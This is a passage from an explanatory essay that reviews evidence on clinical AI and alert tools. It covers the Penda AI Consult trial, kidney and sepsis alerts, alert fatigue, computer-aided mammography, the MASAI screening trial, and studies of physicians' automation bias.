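The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged that 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions on whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

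Clinicians ignored the advice completely in at most 232 of those 716 unjustified decisions. In at least 484, they followed some of the advice and the panel still disagreed with the decision. Clinicians acted on 77% of red alerts if every partial response counts as a success, but the figure is a quarter as high if only full compliance counts.

But the panel worked from records, while the clinicians had the patient in front of them. One clinician in the earlier study complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting up everything they swallowed. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that the advice was helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Safe and appropriate advice can still not be worth acting on, especially in a clinic where staff may see five or six patients an hour.

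Penda's coaching may also have made a difference. Agweyu and colleagues wanted to test the tool under routine conditions, so they added no incentives or enforcement to encourage clinicians to use it. In the earlier study, treatment errors fell clearly only after Penda began pressing clinicians to respond to the alerts.

### No benefit, or one too small to detect

The trial's other measurements give some support to the view that the tool did nothing for patients. The panel rated notes written with the tool as better, with higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But the researchers found no clear change in several specific decisions, including correct antibiotic use, treatment for high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children. A tool that mainly improved the notes would produce this pattern. (Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so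 they could have missed real changes.)

A modest benefit is also plausible, and the trial was too small to find one. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for a tool that only gives advice. If failures instead fell by 12.7%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, they would drop from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Under the trial's planning assumptions, a study of this size would have about a one in nine chance of detecting that reduction. A reliable test would need roughly 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of 139,000.

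The two studies together also show why better decisions may barely affect outcomes in primary care. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so most of those errors can't have caused one within two weeks. Many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

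The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. A configuration error briefly gave some of its clinicians access, and clinicians from both groups worked in the same clinics. The trial also began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some of the comparison group may already have spent weeks learning from the alerts. Any such benefit would make the tool look less useful than it is.

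A small benefit seems more likely than none, but the argument for it depends on the statistical adjustment and on an earlier study that OpenAI funded and helped to write. The trial's estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The model cost about four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000. If the estimate is right, each avoided failure cost about $8, before staff time and the cost of building and supporting the software. A clinic could reasonably adopt the tool at that cost without being sure that it works. Relying on it to make up for fewer or less experienced staff would be much harder to justify.

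### A correct alert that may have done harm

The worst plausible result for AI Consult was that it made no difference, but a trial of a much simpler alert raised the possibility of harm. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that hospital staff often overlook because it causes no symptoms of its own. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The software looked for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. It applied the standard definition of the condition directly, so it wrongly identified only 11 of the patients as having kidney injury, all because of laboratory errors.

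The software randomised each patient to visible or silent alerts. A visible alert appeared whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened the patient's record. The prescriber could silence it for 48 hours by agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis. The alert linked to a list of tests the prescriber could order, but did not recommend a treatment for the particular patient.

Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with visible alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. Staff had noticed the alerts, since they recorded kidney injury more often when alerts were visible (70% against 63%). They also ordered intravenous fluids somewhat more often (38.4% against 34.8%), but did not consult kidney specialists more often. Doctors have no proven treatment that reverses kidney injury in general, so the alerts may have given them little to act on.

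At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of the patients with visible alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of those without (8.6%). Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start reduced the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58 (confidence interval 1.08 to 2.31).

Chance could still explain the increase in deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Dividing a trial's patients in enough ways will eventually produce an alarming difference by chance. At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with alerts, though the difference was well within the range of chance. Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients died in both the alert group and the group without alerts. It would be inconsistent to treat the increase at two hospitals as established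 and ignore the decrease at the other four.

On the other hand, a difference this large would be unlikely in any single comparison if the alert had no effect (P = 0.003). The death rate without alerts also matched the rate at the same two hospitals two years before the trial, so it was not unusually low by chance. Wilson and colleagues consider real harm possible, but they call it premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status. Their caution seems right because the finding comes from 92 deaths at two hospitals.

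The researchers looked for a cause but didn't find one. They suspected extra fluids had overloaded some patients, but differences in fluids did not account for the deaths. Neither did medication, specialist consultations, the kind of staff who received the alert or the number of other alerts. With so few deaths, these analyses could have missed a moderate effect. The remaining explanations are guesses. The alert may have distracted staff from more urgent problems or made them feel they had to act. Teaching hospitals may also have more safeguards against a bad decision, such as an inappropriate drug dose.

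Later evidence suggests that telling staff what to do helps. In another randomised trial by Wilson, with more than 5,000 patients, alerts went out when a patient with kidney injury was taking drugs that could make it worse. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that doctors stopped more of those drugs and that one subgroup of patients did better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Patients with alerts were no less likely to die, but their kidney injury was less likely to get worse.

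### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to alerts as the number of alerts grows, until they disregard even important ones. It has at least two causes. Each alert takes time, so a busy person has to skip some. If an assessment takes ten minutes, the eight assessments per sepsis case that the first Epic model required at Michigan would take 80 minutes. People also learn that most alerts don't matter and stop reading them closely.

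*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes the low rate to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's errors.

However, a low response rate doesn't prove alert fatigue. At Penda, clinicians barely responded to red alerts in the first weeks, when the tool was new and slow and some alerts didn't appear properly. They responded more over time, even though the alerts kept coming. If fatigue had been the main problem, they should have responded less. In the kidney trial, Wilson and colleagues found that the burden of other alerts did not explain the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals.

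Varying the number of alerts would give better evidence of whether the same people respond less when they receive more. Penda did something like this informally while it adjusted the tool. When the threshold for a red alert was too low, clinicians could start ignoring alerts. Many of the excess alerts flagged missing details of the patient's history that clinicians at Penda didn't normally record. It was reasonable to request these details, but recording them all would have drastically changed how clinicians wrote their notes. Penda raised the threshold for missing history and kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure. So a correct alert can still add to alert fatigue if staff don't think it is worth the interruption.

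Raising the threshold also makes the tool flag fewer real problems. Penda tried to limit that loss with the yellow bell, which lets clinicians see a less serious concern without stopping work. It also had to add the green tick, because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen would wait in case an alert was coming. Users of AI agents face a similar problem when the software repeatedly prompts them to approve actions.

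### Sepsis alerts with better results

Some alerts seem to have helped patients. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning tool from Johns Hopkins University, alerts clinicians to possible sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues, which included 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals that used TREWS. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of death was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply a death rate of about 14% with prompt confirmation and nearly 18% without it.

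*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this a trial and gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design the tool. But the study did not randomise the patients, the clinicians or the speed of the response. Clinicians may confirm an alert faster when the ward is quiet or the case is straightforward, and those patients might have done better anyway. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but could account only for those in the records. If clinicians instead hurried to the sickest patients, the study would understate the benefit of responding quickly.

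The study also compared fast and slow responses to the same tool, so its results don't show how many deaths a hospital should expect with and without TREWS. Doctors who confirmed an alert within three hours might have recognised many of those cases just as quickly without it.

Research on kidney alerts gives reason for caution about results like these. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better patient outcomes, while the three randomised trials were less favourable and suggested harm in some groups. Few studies of sepsis alerts measure outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies and found only three that measured more than diagnostic accuracy. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received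 antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the other group.

The strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives comes from a randomised trial in Saudi Arabia with about 60,000 patients on 45 hospital wards. The alert used no machine learning and went off when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. All the wards began with silent alerts, and groups of them switched to visible ones every two months in random order. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports significantly fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts.

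The hospitals had also planned how staff should respond to a sepsis alert. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, who were expected to acknowledge it, and staff were trained to respond. The kidney alert did not go to nurses. Sepsis also has a treatment that works better when it starts early, so a faster response is more likely to help.

The Saudi trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and visible alerts became more common as the COVID-19 pandemic went on. The researchers therefore had to separate the alert's effect from changes in patients and care over the same months, which is harder than comparing two groups at the same time. They also tested the alert together with the training and the expected response, so the trial can't show what effect the alert would have had alone.

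## Missed cases when the tool raises no alert

People have to find the errors that a tool does not flag, and they may look less carefully when the screen shows no warning. Missing a problem because the tool did not flag it is called an error of omission. This is one form of automation bias, which means relying on automated output in place of one's own checking; the other form is following wrong advice. In the inequality for whether a tool helps, errors of omission lower u1, the share of unflagged errors that people still catch.

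The most detailed evidence comes from breast screening. US radiologists have had software to help them read mammograms (breast X-rays) since 1998, and many of the cancers they missed later appear in cancer registries.

### Why a missing flag reassures people

People can often reasonably take a missing flag as evidence that a case has no error. In the invented example of 10,000 cases, the tool leaves 9,330 unflagged, and 20 of those contain an error. An unflagged case therefore has about a 0.2% chance of containing an error, compared with 2% across all cases. A busy person could sensibly spend less time on it.

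But if people stop searching the unflagged cases, nobody will find those 20 errors. The 0.2% also depends on the tool's sensitivity being 90%. With a sensitivity of 33%, which the Michigan researchers found for Epic's first sepsis model, the tool in the example would miss 134 errors, and 1.4% of unflagged cases would contain an error. A missing flag would then be only weak evidence that a case has no error, but users couldn't see that on the screen.

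### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer, and the radiologist then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The Food and Drug Administration approved the first such product in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

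Much of the early support came from laboratory tests of whether the software could mark cancers on selected mammograms. Some clinical studies used "sequential reading", in which the radiologist records a decision before seeing the marks and another after. This design can count the additional cancers found with the marks, but it is poorly suited to finding errors of omission, because the radiologist finishes an unaided search before the absence of a mark could cut that search short.

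Records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states include seven facilities that adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption, and biopsies rose by 19.7%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the increase could be due to chance. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed (4.15 before and 4.20 after). These results show clear harm from false marks, but not from missing ones.

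Lehman and colleagues had data on more cancers. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 from the same period read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specificity was almost identical, so the extra false alarms of the earlier period had disappeared. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD.

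The result was worse for CAD among the 107 radiologists who used it only some of the time. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, and the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Comparing radiologists with themselves rules out the explanation that less skilled radiologists used CAD more. But it doesn't rule out differences between patients, since some radiologists used CAD at one site and not at another. The interval also comes close to 1, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution. The result is suggestive evidence of errors of omission, and fairly good evidence that CAD wasn't providing the benefit for which insurers paid more than $400 million a year.

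An English trial was more favourable to computer-aided detection (CAD). *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports on 31,057 women. For most of them, the mammograms were read both by two people without CAD and by one person with it. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. Reading by one person with CAD led to slightly more women being recalled, 3.9% against 3.4%.

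The English trial is a stronger comparison than the American ones because it tested both methods on the same women. But it tested whether CAD can replace a second radiologist, while the American studies tested whether CAD helps a lone one. Two readers usually find more cancers than one, so the tie implies that CAD helped the single reader, but the trial had no group with a single unaided reader to confirm this. Readers could also have missed cancers because CAD had not marked them, and the totals would still tie if the marks helped them find as many others.

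### Cancers that the software did not mark

To find errors of omission, researchers have to look separately at the cancers the software missed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues did this in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), using 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. They chose the cases so that CAD had failed on 20 of the cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong places. Twenty British readers saw the cases with CAD's output, and 19 others later saw them without it.

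| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The readers with CAD recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as the readers without it. Some of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. When Alberdi and colleagues removed six of these, the share of unmarked cancers recalled rose to 33% with CAD and 54% without, so the gap remained.

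The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer cases of every type, including cancers that CAD had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance explains the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers, it would also explain nine points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, and the remaining 16 would be due to the missing marks.

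The readers had reason to trust CAD. All 20 had used it in an earlier trial, in which it left between 7 and 13 cases unmarked in each set of 60, and only one or two of those were cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told the readers about the change. Few seem to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought CAD had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

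Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. Readers may end their search early and never see the abnormality, or they may see it, feel unsure, and take the missing mark as a sign that it is harmless. In the second case they are using CAD to diagnose, although its designers meant it only to draw attention to areas worth examining. These readers had been told to search the film before looking at the marks, which might help with the first problem but would do little about the second.

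Findings from other reader studies differ on how common the effect is. Lehman and colleagues cite one in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it, at least for lesions without calcium deposits. They also cite a larger study of digital mammograms in which CAD had no effect on radiologists' decisions.

### Help for some readers and harm for others

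An average of no effect can mean that people ignored the tool, or that it helped in some cases and harmed in others. In the earlier British trial, 50 readers each judged 180 cases twice, once with CAD and once without, and CAD made no significant difference to their average sensitivity or specificity. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the 60 cancers in that trial. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and each reader's skill, also without CAD, as the share of cancers the reader caught minus the share of normal cases the reader wrongly recalled.

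For the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six most skilled readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The average hid both effects because they amounted to roughly 32 more decisions to recall a cancer in the first group and 13 fewer in the second, out of about 3,000 decisions on cancers in the trial.

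CAD had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, so it gave the least help where readers needed it most. Strigini and colleagues had used a model of easy and difficult cancers to warn of this weakness. A missing mark can also do more harm when the reader is skilled enough to spot some of the harder cancers, since a less skilled reader would have missed them anyway.

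The harm to the most skilled readers is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues set the group boundaries after seeing where the effects were largest, and the finding is based on 89 decisions by six people. Those six were also chosen because they did well without CAD, so some of them were probably lucky in that round and would have done worse in a second one, with or without CAD. Without CAD, they caught 40% of the harder cancers, compared with 29% for everyone else. A drop of 14.5 points would put them at about 26%, close to the others. The researchers checked for this and doubt that it had much influence, but their check was indirect.

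There is better evidence that weaker readers gain more from AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists.

### Where readers look

Eye tracking can help show whether readers search less when a modern AI tool fails to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of ten readers from the UK's national screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with AI marks on the screen. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and wrongly marked 14 normal ones.

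On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The number of points they fixed their gaze on fell by only 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Searching less probably explains some of the missed cancers, but the readers may well have looked at others and dismissed them, which is Alberdi and colleagues' second explanation.

The readers did better with AI on the normal cases it had wrongly marked, where their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI and only two did with it, even though the AI had placed three marks. Those marks carried suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, and readers may have found such low scores reassuring. Or they may have become less willing to recall anyone by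 the second round, which would also account for part of the fall in sensitivity. Every reader worked without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from that of seeing the cases again.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports changes in eye movements only when the AI was wrong. Readers couldn't tell when it was wrong, so one would expect them to search less in every case without marks. But the set contained only six normal cases that the AI left unmarked, too few to test this properly.

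In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. Focusing on the marked areas saves effort when the AI has marked the right ones, but it makes a cancer elsewhere easier to miss.

### Why behaviour in a study differs from practice

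Readers in a study know that researchers will check every answer, so they may search harder than usual. They also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, so they may recall patients more freely. Alberdi and colleagues cite a comparison that found only a weak correlation between mammogram readers' accuracy on test cases and their accuracy in the clinic.

Cancers are also far more common in these studies than in practice. They made up half of the cases in Alberdi and colleagues' set and two-thirds in Taib and colleagues' set, compared with about one in 200 mammograms in Lehman and colleagues' study. Researchers include so many cancers because a realistic set would need thousands of cases to contain enough of them.

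People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Someone who has found nothing in a hundred cases is likely to decide sooner that the next one is normal too. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, described this effect to Diagnostic Imaging (2025) and said that using AI to remove half of the cases a radiologist reads would do little to reduce it, because the share with cancer would rise only from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

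The prevalence effect means that readers in a study probably catch more cancers than they would at work, with or without a tool. It doesn't by itself explain the gap between Alberdi and colleagues' two groups, because both groups saw the same cases. It's less clear whether a missing mark does more damage when cancers are rare. It might, because radiologists would have more reason to trust the absence of a mark and would rarely find out that they had been wrong. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 25 cancers, and a tool that misses one in ten would leave only two or three unmarked. Placing known cancers among routine cases could show how often radiologists catch the unmarked ones.

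However, studies that deliberately include many of the tool's failures exaggerate the total harm. If Taib and colleagues' 32-point fall also occurred in practice, with a tool that misses 10% of cancers, overall sensitivity would drop by 3.2 points. Readers would make up that loss if the tool's marks helped them catch an extra 3.6% of the other cancers. So errors of omission can be common among the cases a tool misses even when the tool improves screening overall.

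### The Swedish MASAI trial

A large trial of modern AI found such an improvement in live screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the final results of MASAI, which randomised 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These include any cancers missed through errors of omission.

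| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, just meets that test. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that AI-supported screening is unlikely to miss many more cancers, but it does not show that it misses fewer.

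The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. But there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, so most of the 76 extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Radiologists may have caught many of them early, to the patients' benefit, and Lund University describes most of them as small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some may have grown so slowly that finding them made no difference. Researchers would need longer follow-up to distinguish the two groups.

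MASAI used AI differently from the old CAD systems. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see every score, but the software marked suspicious areas only on examinations scored 8 to 10. The older software placed about two marks on the average case, so radiologists had to dismiss thousands of false marks for each extra cancer they might find.

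The AI's score also determined which examinations got a second reader. Lund University reports a 44% reduction in reading work, which implies that roughly one examination in eight had one. In that group, the second reader had a chance to catch a cancer the first had missed. Cancers were also more common in that group, which should weaken the prevalence effect. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, including those with low scores.

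Errors of omission would be most likely in low-scoring examinations, where a single radiologist saw a reassuring score and no marks. The interval cancer rate includes any cancers missed this way, so such errors cannot have been common enough to outweigh the benefits by much. But the trial did not compare how often radiologists caught the AI's misses with and without seeing its output. It also can't show how much of the success came from better software and how much from the way radiologists used it. The radiologists knew which examinations had AI support, but they were doing routine work over 20 months, so they were less likely to make a special effort for the researchers than radiologists in a reader study.

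AI can also be used without showing people a reassuring result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This worked better than conventional reading. A missing mark cannot influence radiologists who never see the marks, though they might still search less carefully if they know that software will check the case afterwards. This use of AI lacks one of the main attractions of the MASAI approach, because it saves no reading time.

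## Accepting wrong advice and losing skill

People can also follow a tool's wrong advice and make mistakes they would not have made alone. These are errors of commission, the other form of automation bias. In the invented example of 10,000 cases, someone who mishandles one of the 490 wrongly flagged cases because of the flag makes this kind of error. A language model that proposes a whole diagnosis probably creates more opportunities for such errors, because its user can adopt a complete and plausible wrong answer.

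### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers often put every error of commission down to automation bias, but people accept wrong advice for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Some people trust machines too much. A doctor might accept a claim from software that she would have questioned from a colleague. Showing her how the software fails could help.

Wrong information can also mislead people whatever its source. A mistaken referral letter can lead to a wrong diagnosis as easily as a mistaken chatbot can, and training people about AI would do little to prevent that.

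Accepting advice with little checking can also be a sensible policy. Suppose a tool is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 800. If she accepts all the tool's advice, she makes 50 errors instead of 200. She could do better still by checking the advice, but only if she corrected more wrong answers than she overturned right ones. Such a case is plausible. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial, found that a language model working alone outscored physicians, including those who could consult it.

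### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual references. A random half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which version each participant had received graded the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

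Scores averaged 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

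These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses corresponds to a gap of about 29 points on the cases with errors. That is a large effect, especially since some physicians never looked at the advice.

Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show that because everyone had the training. Medical students seem to have similar trouble. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year students who had attended a lecture on AI's limitations did not reliably tell when AI had helped their reasoning and when it had harmed it.

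### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same

The trial's registration, listed in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source lowers diagnostic accuracy, so the gap doesn't show that physicians gave the advice special weight because it came from a machine.

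The objection seems right, because both groups in the trial received advice from the same model. The comparison can show the effect of wrong advice but not the effect of its source. To measure the effect of the source, researchers would need a control group that received the same wrong text under the name of a human colleague. If scores fell equally in both groups, the advice misled physicians regardless of who they thought wrote it. Any further fall under the AI label would measure the effect of believing that a machine wrote the advice. The researchers would also have to describe the colleague and the AI as equally accurate, because physicians can reasonably defer more to an adviser they believe is more accurate.

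The 14-point gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. Without a group that received no advice, we don't know how these physicians would have scored alone. If they would have averaged 73%, the flawed recommendations left them no worse off overall than having no AI, but if they would have averaged 85%, the flawed recommendations caused the whole gap by making them worse.

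Neither comparison would show whether the physicians' reliance on the model was sensible. The advice contained errors in half of the cases, so relying on it was bound to work badly, even if the same degree of reliance would work well with a reliable tool. As with the mammogram studies that included many of the AI's misses, a tool that is seldom wrong would cause much less harm overall. Researchers could test for excessive trust by varying how often the advice is wrong, telling the physicians the error rate, and checking whether they rely on the advice less as it gets worse.

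*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* reports that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. Even if a colleague's mistake would be just as misleading, a hospital still has reason to address wrong advice from software. The paper points out that designers can change how software presents its advice, though they can't regulate what doctors tell each other.

### Reminders and confidence signals

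A follow-up trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, was designed to test one such change. The plan was to enrol 50 physicians from January 2026 and have them use a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The intervention combines a reminder of the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The main question is whether physicians then accept fewer incorrect recommendations.

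The intervention's general reminder gives physicians a reason to be cautious but doesn't help them decide which advice to doubt. If a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and the reminder makes physicians reject one recommendation in five at random, they will reject two wrong ones and 18 right ones. The confidence signal can direct their doubt to particular cases, but only if the model's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. A mistake made with high confidence would be shown in a reassuring colour, which might make it harder to catch than if there were no signal.

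A fall in the acceptance of wrong advice is not enough to show that nudges work, because physicians also need to keep accepting right advice. They may already reject too much of it. Medical Economics describes research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to override software even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the topic find this effect, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

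### Learning from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether users work out for themselves that a tool is unreliable once they see enough of its results. Its two online experiments involved 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well for both groups in one experiment and did nothing for either in the other.

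| | Drug worked | Drug did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
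| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when they chose whom to treat, and at the end they still believed that the drug worked better for patients with the favourable label. Only the 105 physicians in the experiment with the working drug rated the AI's reliability, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Those who rated it lower did not follow the labels significantly less, so asking users how much they trust a tool may be a poor way to measure how much they rely on it.

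When the drug worked, the physicians' treatment choices made the labels look accurate. The treatment rates in the table imply that about 65% of "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. To notice that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

Even that comparison would have been weak evidence. The average physician treated about 27 patients with the favourable label and 17 with the other, and with so few patients, a true difference of 20 points in recovery would be hard to rule out. Nobody had given the physicians a reason to doubt the AI, either, so continuing to believe the labels was a mistake but not a very unreasonable one.

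Believing that the useless drug worked is harder to defend, though it has less to do with AI. For patients with the favourable label, the average rating in both experiments was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have judged the drug by that percentage and ignored how many patients recovered without it.

Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, using labels they did not attribute to an AI. This fits the argument by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, since a wrong label can apparently mislead people even when they aren't told it came from an AI. The two studies differed in their participants as well as in how they described the labels, so we can't tell from them whether mentioning AI made the effect stronger.

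### Unaided colonoscopy after AI

People who use a tool for long enough might also get worse at doing the work without it, which researchers call deskilling. Penda's clinicians seemed to learn from their alerts, but a colonoscopy study suggests that clinicians can lose skill instead.

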